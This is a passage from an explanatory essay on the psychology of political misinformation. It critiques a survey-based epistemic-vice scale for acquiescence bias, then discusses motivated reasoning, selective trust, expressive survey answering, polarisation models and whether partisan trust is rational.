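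An invented example shows how much a few such people can distort the results. Suppose 8 per cent of a sample agree with nearly everything, and so average 4 on both the vice scale and the myths (standard deviation 0.3 on each). The other 92 per cent answer carefully, averaging 2 on the vice scale (standard deviation 0.7) and 1.5 on the myths (standard deviation 0.5). Within each group, vice and belief are unrelated.

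The correlation in the whole sample is the covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since the scores are unrelated within each group, the covariance comes entirely from the distance between the groups:

covariance = 0.08 × 0.92 × (4 − 2) × (4 − 1.5) = 0.368

The 8 per cent also widen the spread of scores, so the standard deviations for the whole sample are 0.87 for vice and 0.83 for the myths:

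correlation = 0.368 ÷ (0.87 × 0.83) ≈ 0.51

A researcher would report that epistemic vice explains about a quarter of the variance in false belief, but the correlation would be zero if she removed the 8 per cent.

### Were there such people in the sample?

Careless answers are common enough in online surveys for this to be a realistic worry. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, cite estimates that 4 to 30 per cent of people on online survey panels give problematic answers, and note that those answers lean towards "yes". In a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 4 per cent of Americans said that they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent Covid-19. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in July, and added questions to catch bad respondents, such as whether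 they had ever suffered a fatal heart attack or ate concrete for its high iron content. Every report of swallowing household cleaners came from someone who had failed such checks.

The same people can create correlations between answers to unrelated questions. Litman and colleagues describe a large US study of adolescents in which 253 respondents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who later met them could confirm only two cases. Respondents who gave such false answers also tended to give extreme answers elsewhere, which exaggerated differences between groups and led to retractions of published papers.

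Litman and colleagues used a different panel and asked what people had done, so their finding does not show that the 13 per cent in the Covid-19 study who said that drinking methanol, ethanol or bleach prevents the disease were also careless. But there is a direct sign of trouble in the validation study's responses to a false control statement, that the United States gained independence in 1912. The average answer on the five-point scale was 1.70, with a standard deviation of 1.23. If nobody had called the statement true, the standard deviation could not have been higher than about 0.95. To produce the published figures, at least 7 per cent of respondents must have called it probably or definitely true.

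Poor knowledge of history may explain some of the 7 per cent, but it is unlikely to explain most of them, since two thirds of the sample of US residents reported a degree. Meyer and colleagues nevertheless kept the full sample of 998 in their analysis.

The same doubt applies to the strong correlation that the validation study found between the vice scale and "overclaiming", which means claiming to be familiar with things that do not exist. Meyer and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that vice affects behaviour as well as belief. But survey researchers also ask about things that do not exist to catch people who say yes to everything. Litman and colleagues, for example, asked respondents whether they knew what the invented word "wuttlet" means. An arrogant person and an inattentive one would both claim to know, and the correlation does not distinguish them.

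Acquiescence might also explain why educated respondents believed more myths, when Meyer and colleagues expected them to believe fewer, a result they say they cannot account for. Among respondents without a bachelor's degree, the correlation between vice and belief fell from 0.76 to 0.48, which reduces the explained variance from 58 to 23 per cent. Both results would make sense if some people clicked through the survey carelessly and reported degrees they did not have. But the less educated respondents may have differed less from one another, which would also lower the correlation.

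### How the scale lost its reversed statements

Researchers usually guard against acquiescence by including some statements that a person of good character would agree with. The first version of the scale, which Meyer and colleagues tested in an earlier study of 799 people on Mechanical Turk, had forty statements, half expressing vice ("I tend to make decisions based on my gut feeling") and half expressing virtue ("I carefully think things through").

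The answers divided almost perfectly by whether a statement expressed vice or virtue, regardless of which vice it concerned. The vice statements correlated at 0.64 with belief in conspiracy theories, while the virtue statements, scored in reverse, correlated at only 0.22. Meyer and colleagues recognised that this pointed to a bias in how people answered. They kept the vice statements, which had the higher correlation, arguing that theory gave them strong reason to expect vice and conspiracy belief to go together. They added that scales mixing both kinds of statement have their own problems, since careless readers can miss the reversal.

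The choice is hard to defend if the purpose is to measure how strongly vice predicts false belief. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, raises the correlation for the vice statements because the same people agree with both them and the conspiracy theories. It lowers the correlation for the virtue statements because agreeing with those counts as a lack of vice. The true correlation probably lies between the two. Keeping the statements that correlated most strongly with conspiracy belief also made the finished scale more likely to predict similar beliefs well.

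### How much of the correlation survives?

Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the whole result. With the numbers in the invented example, about 27 per cent of the sample would have to agree with everything to produce a correlation of 0.76 if vice and belief were otherwise unrelated. In the Covid-19 study, only 13 per cent endorsed five or more myths. If 8 per cent agreed with everything, vice and belief would still need a correlation of about 0.57 among the remaining 92 per cent for the correlation in the whole sample to reach 0.76. Vice would then explain roughly a third of the variance among careful respondents, rather than 58 per cent.

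One difference in the Covid-19 data cannot be due to people who agree with everything. Meyer and colleagues identified 264 respondents who scored high on rigidity but low on indifference, which means they generally rejected the indifference statements. Their average rating of the myths was 1.94, compared with 1.31 for the 536 people who scored low on both. Rigid but curious thinkers therefore found the myths somewhat more believable, though their average rating was still close to "probably false". The group that leaned towards believing the myths, with an average of 3.48, was the 184 people who scored high on both parts of the scale, and this group would also include anyone who agreed with everything.

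Meyer and Alfano report two studies that provide better evidence in their chapter of the collection Alfano co-edited. They measured intellectual humility instead of vice, using a 23-item questionnaire that includes reversed statements, and excluded people who failed an attention check. In the first study, 382 of 1,357 Mechanical Turk participants (28 per cent) failed the check, compared with only 13 of 1,011 participants in the second.

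Humility still predicted belief in conspiracy theories and fake news, but much less well than the vice scale did. Adding it to demographic variables, party, religion and news habits raised the explained variance by 5 to 11 percentage points. In the second study, the gain for conspiracy theories reached 16 points when Meyer and Alfano entered the humility questionnaire's four dimensions separately. The vice scale had added 25 points for the same conspiracy theories and 32 for fake news, on top of a shorter list of demographic variables.

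Humility is only one virtue, so a broader measure might predict more. Still, the difference is what we would expect if acquiescence had inflated the earlier figures. Party was also a stronger predictor in these studies. In the first, it predicted belief in fake news slightly more strongly than humility did, with standardised coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25. In the second, humility was the stronger predictor, at 0.32 compared with 0.18 for party.

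### Does vice cause the belief?

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that vice causes false belief, because they observed people only once and did not intervene. In the chapter on humility, Meyer and Alfano think it most plausible that character leads to false beliefs, but they accept that false beliefs could instead affect character, or that something else could cause both. They also suggest a loop in which people's vices draw them into conspiracy theories that then make their thinking worse. To test these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

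Self-reports may also miss some vices. Cassam argues that "stealthy" vices prevent the people who have them from noticing them, so an arrogant man may sincerely deny that he is too confident. Meyer and colleagues reply that this problem, together with people's wish to look good, should make the correlation too low rather than too high. They may be right about vices that people hide or overlook, but we don't know how much, if at all, this offsets the effect of acquiescence.

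Some people may also score high on rigidity for good reasons. Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, argues that most of our justified beliefs about vaccines or carbon taxes rest on expert testimony, and that we should not lose confidence in those beliefs when we discover that we cannot explain how these things work. A woman who trusts her doctor about a vaccine but knows little immunology could honestly agree that she has strong opinions on an issue she doesn't know much about. The scale would count that answer as a sign of vice, although on Levy's view her confidence may be entirely justified.

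Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, accepts the correlation but doubts that social media users could protect themselves from misinformation by becoming less indifferent and less rigid. His main reason is that the myths in the study were so implausible. Nothing in the study suggests that a more curious and flexible person would be less likely to believe that Covid-19 vaccines are dangerous or that fraud was rampant in the 2020 election, and Millar thinks claims like these do far more harm than a myth about pepper.

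The validation study's use of conspiracy theories only partly answers this, because most of those theories are far-fetched too. Other research supports Millar. An article on the website Brewminate cites a study by Frenken and colleagues (2024), who found that thinking styles and cognitive skills were associated with belief in extremely implausible conspiracy theories but not in plausible ones. A moment's thought is enough to cast doubt on the claim about pepper, but someone who doesn't know how election officials count postal votes may think carefully about a false claim about the process and still believe it.

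Millar also objects that the study measured only belief. He argues that falsehoods make people's views less accurate even when people recognise them as false, partly by counteracting the accurate information they come across. If so, a person with no epistemic vices would still be worse off for having seen falsehoods. The study did not measure sharing either, so it does not show whether people with high vice scores pass on more of what they believe.

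Finally, Millar doubts that anyone knows how to remove these vices. People with these vices freely admit that they feel sure of things without much evidence, and he wonders what training could persuade them that this is a mistake. Meyer and colleagues claim only that education might help if the vices turn out to cause false beliefs and can be changed. Gollwitzer (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, reports "moderate support" for the idea that humility helps people revise their beliefs, but concludes that other ways of combating misinformation may be preferable.

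## How party identity leads to a false belief

A Republican voter who told a pollster in September 2024 that Haitians in Springfield were eating pets might have had any of three reasons. She might have wanted the story to be true, and so examined it less strictly than she would a story that embarrassed her side. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. She might have had no such wish but trusted Trump and Vance more than the city officials who contradicted them, which is selective trust. Or she might have doubted the story but endorsed it to show her support for Trump, which is expressive answering. In that case, the poll recorded a false belief that she did not hold.

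### Motivated reasoning

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, explain motivated reasoning about political facts by how a person's beliefs affect her own life. One voter's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy, so she loses nothing by being wrong. But if she disagrees with her friends and colleagues, she can lose their trust and sometimes economic opportunities. If they treat the question as a test of loyalty, she is better off believing what they believe, whether or not it is true. Kahan and colleagues call the resulting bias identity-protective cognition. They think the conditions for it are rare, because few factual questions become tests of loyalty. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

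People cannot decide to believe what is convenient, so the incentive has to work through the way they handle evidence. They might check unwelcome arguments more often than welcome ones. Suppose that each time a reader checks a sound argument, there is a 30 per cent chance that she thinks she has found a flaw and rejects it. If she checks welcome arguments once and unwelcome arguments four times, she rejects 30 per cent of the sound welcome arguments and 76 per cent of the sound unwelcome ones (1 − 0.7⁴). She does each check honestly and may well consider herself careful, but wherever her group is wrong, she will reject most of the sound arguments against its position.

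Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, argues that people accept a falsehood more readily, and resist its correction more, when the falsehood affirms their identity than when it threatens that identity.

In *The partisan brain*, Van Bavel and Pereira express the same trade-off as a formula. The value of an accurate belief to a person is the weight she gives to accuracy, minus the weight of her other goals, such as belonging, status and moral values. If the other goals weigh more, she adopts her party's belief, whether or not it is true. Scientists and jurors belong to groups that expect accuracy, so their social goals add to the value of an accurate belief. The formula implies that partisan bias should shrink if people care more about accuracy or find belonging outside their party. Without an independent measure of the weights, though,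 the formula can fit almost any result.

### The skin-cream experiment

To show motivated reasoning at work, an experiment has to catch people reasoning differently when the conclusion is unwelcome. In 2013 Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 US adults a table of results from a fictional experiment and asked what it showed. In one version, the experiment tested a cream for skin rashes. The puzzle worked like this one, which uses invented numbers:

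| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Only 71 per cent of users improved, compared with 83 per cent of non-users. The cream can still seem to work, because most users improved, and twice as many users as non-users did. But there were more users to begin with. Kahan and colleagues chose their own numbers so that relying on either of these comparisons, most users improving or more users than non-users improving, would give the wrong answer.

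Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. By swapping the column headings, the researchers could make the table show that the ban either reduced or increased crime.

People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban question, answers split along political lines, most widely among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics.

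This result was influential because it suggested that better reasoning makes partisans more biased, but it has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 people from a nationally representative US panel, using gun control and four other divisive topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But skill with numbers helped them equally whether or not the answer suited them.

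On gun control, the pattern was in the opposite direction. Politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half, although the contrast between the halves was not statistically significant. Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the original finding. One succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results.

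The 9-point effect is still evidence that politics influences how people read data. But the effect is modest, and the larger study gives no reason to think clever people are more prone to it.

### Selective trust

Selective trust can lead two people to opposite conclusions even if neither wants a particular answer. Suppose Ruth, a Republican, and Dan, a Democrat, hear a claim that voting machines in one county lost thousands of votes. Both initially give it a probability of 0.5. They then read a Republican newspaper that asserts the claim and a Democratic newspaper that denies it.

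Ruth trusts the Republican paper at 0.8, meaning that she expects it to report the truth 80 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. She trusts the Democratic paper at 0.6. The Republican paper's report is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The Democratic paper's denial is only two thirds as likely if the claim is true (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If the papers make their errors independently, Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply her starting odds of 1 by both numbers:

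odds = 1 × 4 × ⅔ = 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73

Dan trusts the papers the other way round, so he multiplies by 1.5 for the Republican report and by 0.25 for the Democratic denial. His odds are 3 to 8, a probability of about 0.27. Ruth and Dan have the same evidence, and neither was careless, since each gave weight to both papers and calculated correctly. This doesn't settle whether they were right to trust their own side's paper more.

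If the two sides' newspapers kept disagreeing, Ruth's and Dan's beliefs would quickly diverge. After three such pairs of reports, Ruth would be at 0.95 and Dan at 0.05. This assumes the newspapers investigate independently. If they copy from one another, Ruth and Dan should count the copies as a single report.

If both papers asserted the claim, Ruth and Dan would both reach 0.86. Selective trust therefore divides people only over questions on which their sources disagree, unless they expect the other side to be wrong more often than right. If Ruth trusted the Democratic paper at 0.4, its denial would raise her confidence in the claim to 0.86.

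Researchers can test for selective trust by changing who delivers a message while keeping its content the same. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (Van Doorn, 2024) reviews several such experiments. In one, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate aphorisms. Agreement was high when the aphorisms had no source, but party supporters agreed more with the same words when they were attributed to a politician from their own side, and less when they were attributed to a rival.

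In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2019), people preferred to rely on co-partisans even for help in recognising unfamiliar shapes, a subject on which no party has a position to protect. Van Doorn suggests that participants may have expected co-partisans to be more honest, rather than better at recognising shapes.

Other experiments show that this trust has limits. Fowler and Howell (2023) told people what the leaders of both parties thought about an issue, varying the positions at random. People moved towards the position of the opposing leader as well as their own, as Ruth does when she lets the Democratic paper's denial lower her confidence. Jakesch and colleagues (2022) found that people rarely believed implausible headlines, even from co-partisan sources, and readily believed plausible ones from sources they distrusted. Bayes' theorem predicts the disbelief in implausible headlines.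 If Ruth had thought the claim only 2 per cent likely to begin with, the Republican paper's report would have raised her confidence to about 8 per cent.

Online, the source that matters may be the person who shared the story. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, cite a study in which people's trust in an article on Facebook depended much more on who shared it than on who published it.

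### Why a motive is hard to detect

Once Ruth and Dan disagree, they will also disagree about new evidence, in a way that looks like motivated reasoning. Suppose they read a study which finds that the voting machines worked properly. Beforehand, both think there is an even chance that the study is sound. If it is sound, its answer is correct, and if not, its answer is no better than a coin toss. Afterwards, Ruth should put the chance that the study is sound at 35 per cent, because its finding conflicts with what she already believes, while Dan should put it at 59 per cent. If the study had found that the machines lost votes, these figures would be reversed.

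A researcher would see two partisans each doubt research that contradicts their side and accept research that supports it. Kahan and colleagues reported in 2011 that participants were more likely to regard a scientist as an expert if the scientist held the view that prevailed in their cultural group, although all the scientists were equally qualified. The researchers took this as a sign that people assess evidence to fit their group identities. But people who honestly believed their group's view would also have had some reason to doubt a scientist who rejected it. Political scientists call the difficulty of telling these two explanations apart the observational equivalence problem.

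The example suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Ruth doubts the study, but it should still lower her probability from 0.73 to 0.47, and Dan's from 0.27 to 0.11. Someone protecting her party identity would hardly change her probability, particularly if her party's leader had taken a position. Tappin and colleagues (2023) gave Trump and Biden voters persuasive messages about policy issues. According to van Doorn, the messages changed attitudes by a similar amount even when the voters learned that their own leader disagreed. This is hard to explain if loyalty blocks unwelcome arguments, though the experiment concerned attitudes to policies rather than beliefs about facts.

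Another approach is to measure people's prior beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for these, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. A match with prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is good evidence that prior beliefs are not the whole explanation, although survey questions measure them imperfectly, so some of their influence may remain in the 8.1 points. Selective trust is also an unlikely explanation, because the correct answer depended only on the numbers in the table. But some participants may have ticked the answer that favoured their side without working out what the table showed.

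Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, compared explanations for belief in political news. People might prefer news that fits what they already think, news that supports their values, or news that reflects well on their own party and badly on the other. They favour the last explanation, which is based on party identity. These preferences are hard to separate, however, because a story that makes the other party look bad usually also fits what people already think of it.

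### Answers that people do not believe

Researchers can detect expressive answering by asking a question whose answer respondents can see for themselves. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. The Obama crowd was obviously larger, yet van Doorn reports that Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to say that the Trump photograph showed more people. Respondents did not have to trust anyone to answer, and it is hard to believe that those who chose the Trump photograph saw a larger crowd in it, so they were probably showing support for Trump.

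Van Bavel and Pereira use a related finding as evidence that partisans can disregard what they see. Trump's supporters were more likely than other people to say that the photograph of Obama's crowd came from Trump's inauguration. A simpler explanation is that they believed Trump's claim that his crowd was larger, and so picked the fuller photograph as his. Their mistake would then be due to selective trust, since they would have seen both photographs accurately.

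Most questions do not have such obvious answers, so researchers also pay people to answer correctly. If a Republican says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president but gives a different answer when paid for being correct, she may not have believed her first answer. In an experiment by John Bullock and colleagues, such payments reduced the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers by about 55 per cent, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*.

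The typical effect seems to be smaller. The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies, covering 242 survey questions, that had tried to reduce expressive answering with payments or other methods. These methods reduced the measured difference between the parties by about a quarter, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*.

Even the quarter that disappears may not consist of insincere answers. People rarely have an unemployment figure in their heads, so they work out an answer when someone asks, and money may make them think about it more fairly. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), who also used payments, allow for this in *You Cannot be Serious* when they suggest that partisans give answers favourable to their side even when they have less flattering information "or could have inferred" it. Someone who hides information they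 have is answering expressively, but someone who could have inferred it and did not try may be engaged in motivated reasoning. Bullock and Lenz (2019) conclude in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that differences between the parties' answers often do not come from sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is difficult to determine.

Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, explain that some scholars have welcomed the idea that these answers are insincere, because people who know the truth can still act on it, whatever they say in surveys. But Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a newer study suggesting that partisans' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

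Payments are also less useful for studying rumours than for studying economic statistics. A man who believes the Springfield story, but thinks the researchers accept the official denial, can call the story false just to earn the money. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that he had never believed it.

### Groups that stop listening to each other

People also tend to doubt those who disagree with them. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, use a computer model to show how this doubt can divide a community even if everyone in it wants the truth and shares honest evidence.

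In a hypothetical example, a group of doctors is choosing between two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, but the doctors know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. Those who think B is better prescribe it, and everyone sees their results. The others prescribe A and learn nothing about B from their own patients.

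The doctors take their own results at face value but treat a colleague's results as uncertain, depending on how far apart their beliefs are. In the simpler version of the model, a doctor's confidence that a colleague's reported evidence is real equals

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the difference between their degrees of confidence in B, m is how quickly trust declines with disagreement, and P(E) is how likely the doctor thought the evidence was before hearing the report. If they agree completely, d is 0 and she treats the evidence as certain. Once d × m reaches 1, the formula gives P(E), so the report has no effect on her.

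O'Connor and Weatherall give an example of how the gap can grow. One doctor has a confidence of 0.6 in B and another has 0.3. The more confident doctor treats ten patients with B, and seven recover. Her confidence rises to 0.88, but her colleague only partly trusts her report, so his rises to 0.45. If he had trusted it completely, his confidence would have risen to about 0.68. Both doctors have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has widened from 0.3 to 0.43, so he will trust her next report even less.

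When disagreement had no effect on trust, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the better treatment. When disagreement reduced trust, 50 per cent of communities split permanently, 40 per cent agreed on the truth and 10 per cent agreed on the falsehood, across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried. They caution against taking these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on the settings. Greater mistrust also left more doctors preferring the worse treatment, since those doctors ignored the colleagues who were testing the better one.

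One of the two main assumptions behind the permanent split is that beyond some level of disagreement, people have no influence on each other or push each other the wrong way. If m is 1, even strong opponents retain a little influence and everyone eventually agrees, though this takes two to three times as long as with full trust. If m is 1.1, a doctor at 0.04 ignores a colleague at 0.99, and the split can last. Real people may not follow such a sharp rule, but if they learn from their opponents slowly enough, the practical effect could be similar for many years.

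The other assumption is that doctors who reject B stop testing it. O'Connor and Weatherall describe an earlier model by Hegselmann and Krause in which everyone has at least a weak independent pull towards the truth and eventually finds it. Lasting disagreement is therefore more plausible about events that people know only from others, such as a crime in a distant city, than about things they can check themselves. The doctors' model also contains no misinformation. If some colleagues faked their results, some mistrust would help.

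### Adding party to the network

The doctors don't belong to parties, but Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions can represent party membership. In this model, people judge each other by their agreement on two unrelated questions. In one version, half the group is permanently certain of one answer to the first question and the other half of the opposite answer. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that these views could equally stand for a fixed identity such as party, since they never change.

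When the group split over the second question, opinions on it tended to match the existing split more closely than if trust had depended on each question separately. Stronger mistrust again meant fewer true beliefs. Beliefs can therefore follow party lines even when a claim has nothing to do with either party's values and nobody is protecting an identity.

In the model, however, chance determines which of the two camps adopts the false belief in each simulation. In reality, the false stories people believe tend to flatter their own side, as the Springfield rumour flattered opponents of immigration. Selective trust can explain this if each side's sources mostly produce stories that help that side. Otherwise, people must have some motive that makes flattering stories more believable to them.

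*How neighbourhood ideology shapes misinformation belief in densely tied social networks* (Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2026) builds such a preference into its model. Each person has an ideological intensity between 0 and 1, and each claim is scored from −1 to 1 for how well it aligns with that ideology. People who have not yet taken a position can become believers or fact-checkers, depending on how many of their neighbours are in each group. The model gives extra weight to believing neighbours when the claim suits the person's ideology.

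The effect of this weighting is clearest among people with equal numbers of believing and fact-checking neighbours. With the standard settings and a strongly aligned claim (0.8), a person with maximum ideological commitment who takes a position becomes a believer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for someone with no commitment. If the claim opposes the ideology just as strongly, the committed person's figure falls to about 33 per cent.

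Karimi and colleagues ran the model on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users and on three artificial networks with the same number of people and almost the same number of connections. In the Facebook network and one of the artificial ones, a person's neighbours were often connected to each other. In these two networks, the neighbours' ideological intensity had a much larger effect on whether the person believed an aligned claim than in the other two, and it could matter as much as the person's own. Moderates surrounded by committed partisans became more likely to believe the claim, although no rule in the model makes people respond directly to their neighbours' ideology.

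The model simulates beliefs on a network of real Facebook connections. It assumes that committed people believe aligned claims more readily, so the simulation cannot be evidence that they do. The influence of neighbours is the informative result because it emerges from repeated contact. It suggests that if a survey found a moderate who believed a partisan falsehood, researchers could wrongly attribute her belief to one of her own traits when her friends' commitments explain it.

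## Whether trusting one's own side is an epistemic vice

People who trust their own party more than the other can end up with false beliefs even if they reason correctly from what they hear. Whether the trust itself is an epistemic vice affects how the vice and polarisation explanations of misinformation fit together. If trusting one's own side this much is a vice, polarisation spreads misinformation through that vice, and the two explanations describe different stages of one process. If it is reasonable, people who think well can believe falsehoods and pass them on, and teaching them to think better will not help much.

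Helen is an invented Republican who voted for Donald Trump in 2020. A few days after the election, she hears him say that fraud deprived him of victory, and she believes him. Many real voters believe the same. Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, cites a December 2021 poll in which 71 per cent of Republicans called Joe Biden's victory probably or definitely illegitimate. Most of them seem to have meant it, because survey techniques that discourage people from answering just to show support for their side did not reduce the number of Republicans who endorsed such claims. Millar also cites an experiment in which Trump's supporters became more confident that there had been fraud after they saw his claims, which suggests that those claims helped cause the belief.

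### Shared values as a reason for trust

Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that some forms of partisan trust are consistent with epistemic virtue. Political questions usually involve values as well as facts. Someone who learns that a stranger supports her party learns that the stranger probably shares her values and so, by her own standards, tends to get questions of value right. It would be odd not to give the stranger some extra credit on those questions. Rini applies this to news because sharing a political story also involves a judgement about what is important.

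Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, objects that people often get their values from their party. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky studied cases in which voters' views on an issue no longer matched their party's. The voters changed their view in 53 per cent of these cases and changed party in only 28 per cent. If Helen took her values from Republican leaders, her agreement with them is not independent evidence that they deserve her trust.

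Levendusky's figures, however, measure policy positions, which people can change while keeping the values behind them. Van Doorn, in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, offers a more innocent explanation: voters revise their views because they think the politicians they trust are better informed. Van Doorn adds that party often follows region, class or race, and that people in similar circumstances know things about those circumstances that outsiders miss. Some rural Americans, for example, believe they receive less public money per head than city dwellers. They receive roughly the same, but services cost more per person where few people live, so the money buys less. A neighbour who repeats the claim is wrong about the amount but right that rural areas are worse off.

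Where Helen got her values matters less in her case, because whether officials counted the votes correctly is not a question of values. An objection by the philosopher Alex Worsnip, which both Millar and Woodard cite, is more damaging here. Someone may be good at judging which claims would matter if true without being good at judging which are true. Helen and Trump may agree that election fraud would be a disgrace, but their agreement gives her no evidence about whether it happened.

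The philosopher Neil Levy answers that values also affect how people judge facts. A conservative can reasonably suspect that values distort a liberal's reading of the evidence on climate change. Helen can likewise suspect that a Democratic official would be slow to notice fraud that helped Democrats. But the same reasoning applies to Trump, who had more to gain from the allegation than anyone else. Suppose Helen initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that fraud decided the election, and a 95 per cent chance that Trump would allege it if it had and a 90 per cent chance that he would if it had not. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the allegation should raise her confidence only to about 10.5 per cent.

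People who follow their party on everything face another difficulty. Joshi, in *An Epistemic Challenge for Modern Partisanship*, points out that the two American parties disagree about many issues that have no logical connection, such as abortion and gun control. If Republicans are right about all of them, Democrats must be wrong about all of them, and it is hard to explain why anyone would be so reliably wrong about unrelated things. This gives Helen a reason to be less confident in her party's judgement generally, but no way to identify which of its claims are false.

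### Good reasoning from bad evidence

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, defends people like Helen more fully than Rini does. He had set out to blame bad beliefs on failures of rationality, but changed his mind while writing the book. By a bad belief he means one that conflicts with what the relevant authorities think, even though their view, or the evidence for it, is widely available. He compares people who hold such beliefs to a tourist who reads the tourist office's map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

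Levy's argument depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people have responded to it. Helen can ask what people like her believe, what the people she respects believe, and how far they all agree. Levy regards the answers as genuine evidence. People who accept climate science rely on the same kind of evidence, since very few of them have checked the measurements, and their beliefs are better because they defer to better sources.

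Levy also doubts that people like Helen would do better by investigating for themselves. Cassam holds that we should engage seriously with arguments against what we know, and that we lose our right to be confident if we simply dismiss them. Levy tested this advice on a book by Rex Fleming, an atmospheric scientist who has published in reputable journals and denies that carbon dioxide affects global warming. Levy could barely follow the physics, and thought a proper rebuttal would probably take him hundreds of hours of reading. He thinks a layperson should leave the rebuttal to climate scientists. Someone who set out to investigate election software or statistical patterns in the vote would face much the same problem, and might end up more misled.

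This is a good reason for Helen to rely on other people, but not to rely on Trump. Woodard reports Worsnip's complaint that Rini and Levy treat people's choice of whom to trust as beyond rational criticism. If that were right, even the most unreasonable pattern of trust would justify the beliefs it produced. Worsnip instead argues that people who cannot decide between conflicting sources should suspend judgement. Helen could have done that in November 2020 without learning anything about voting machines.

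Her friends' agreement adds little if they are all repeating Trump, but she could have checked whether Republicans with access to the evidence agreed with him. Georgia's secretary of state, a Republican, certified Biden's victory there after officials had recounted the ballots by hand. On 1 December William Barr, Trump's attorney general, said that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Both men belonged to her party and had no obvious reason to hide a fraud that had lost it the presidency. If she thinks the probability of Barr saying this was 0.9 without decisive fraud and 0.2 with it, his statement should lower her confidence in decisive fraud from 10.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The argument from shared values also supports this conclusion, since it is an argument for listening to Republicans.

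### Shortcuts that others can exploit

Whether Helen would have listened to Barr depends partly on what she had already heard about people who contradict Trump. Nguyen argues that nobody has time to check everything, so everyone uses shortcuts, and other people can exploit any shortcut. For example, Nguyen's own rule for buying alcohol is that the better the label looks, the worse the drink will be, because companies run by marketers tend to neglect the drink itself. The rule works fairly well, but marketers could exploit it by designing plain labels.

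Trusting experts is a shortcut of this kind. Non-experts need experts because they cannot judge a question themselves, and for the same reason they cannot fully check who the experts are. They have to rely on signs such as titles, institutions and a confident manner, which impostors can copy. Nguyen suggests that an organisation that looked authoritative could have won the trust of Oliver, Cassam's conspiracy theorist, and then told him that everyone else was lying. Nguyen does not claim that this happened, only that people who call Oliver gullible should consider the possibility.

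Someone who wants to protect a false belief can tell people in advance to distrust whoever will correct it. In August 2020 Trump said at a rally in Wisconsin that he could lose only if the election was rigged. A supporter who accepted this would take his defeat as proof of fraud, and might conclude that any Republican who certified the result was involved.

Nguyen still holds people responsible for responding to signs that they have made a mistake, provided that they can see those signs. This makes Helen's belief harder to defend as time passes. In the first days after the election, she had little to go on except conflicting statements. By the time of the December 2021 poll, judges had rejected dozens of lawsuits and recounts had confirmed Biden's victory in contested states, and the news had been widely reported. Even if her original mistake was excusable, she had had a year to reconsider.

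### Too much weight on party

Millar thinks that believers like Helen are irrational, but not in any of the usual ways. Motivated reasoning is a common diagnosis, but Millar replies that experiments have not shown it to be the typical cause. In one study, Bayes and colleagues made some Republicans worry about a threat to their group before telling them that most Republicans accept climate change. The threat was meant to make participants want to fit in, but it could also have made them think about what other Republicans believe, which is relevant even to someone who only wants the truth. The message also did not have a significantly greater effect on the participants who had been made to worry.

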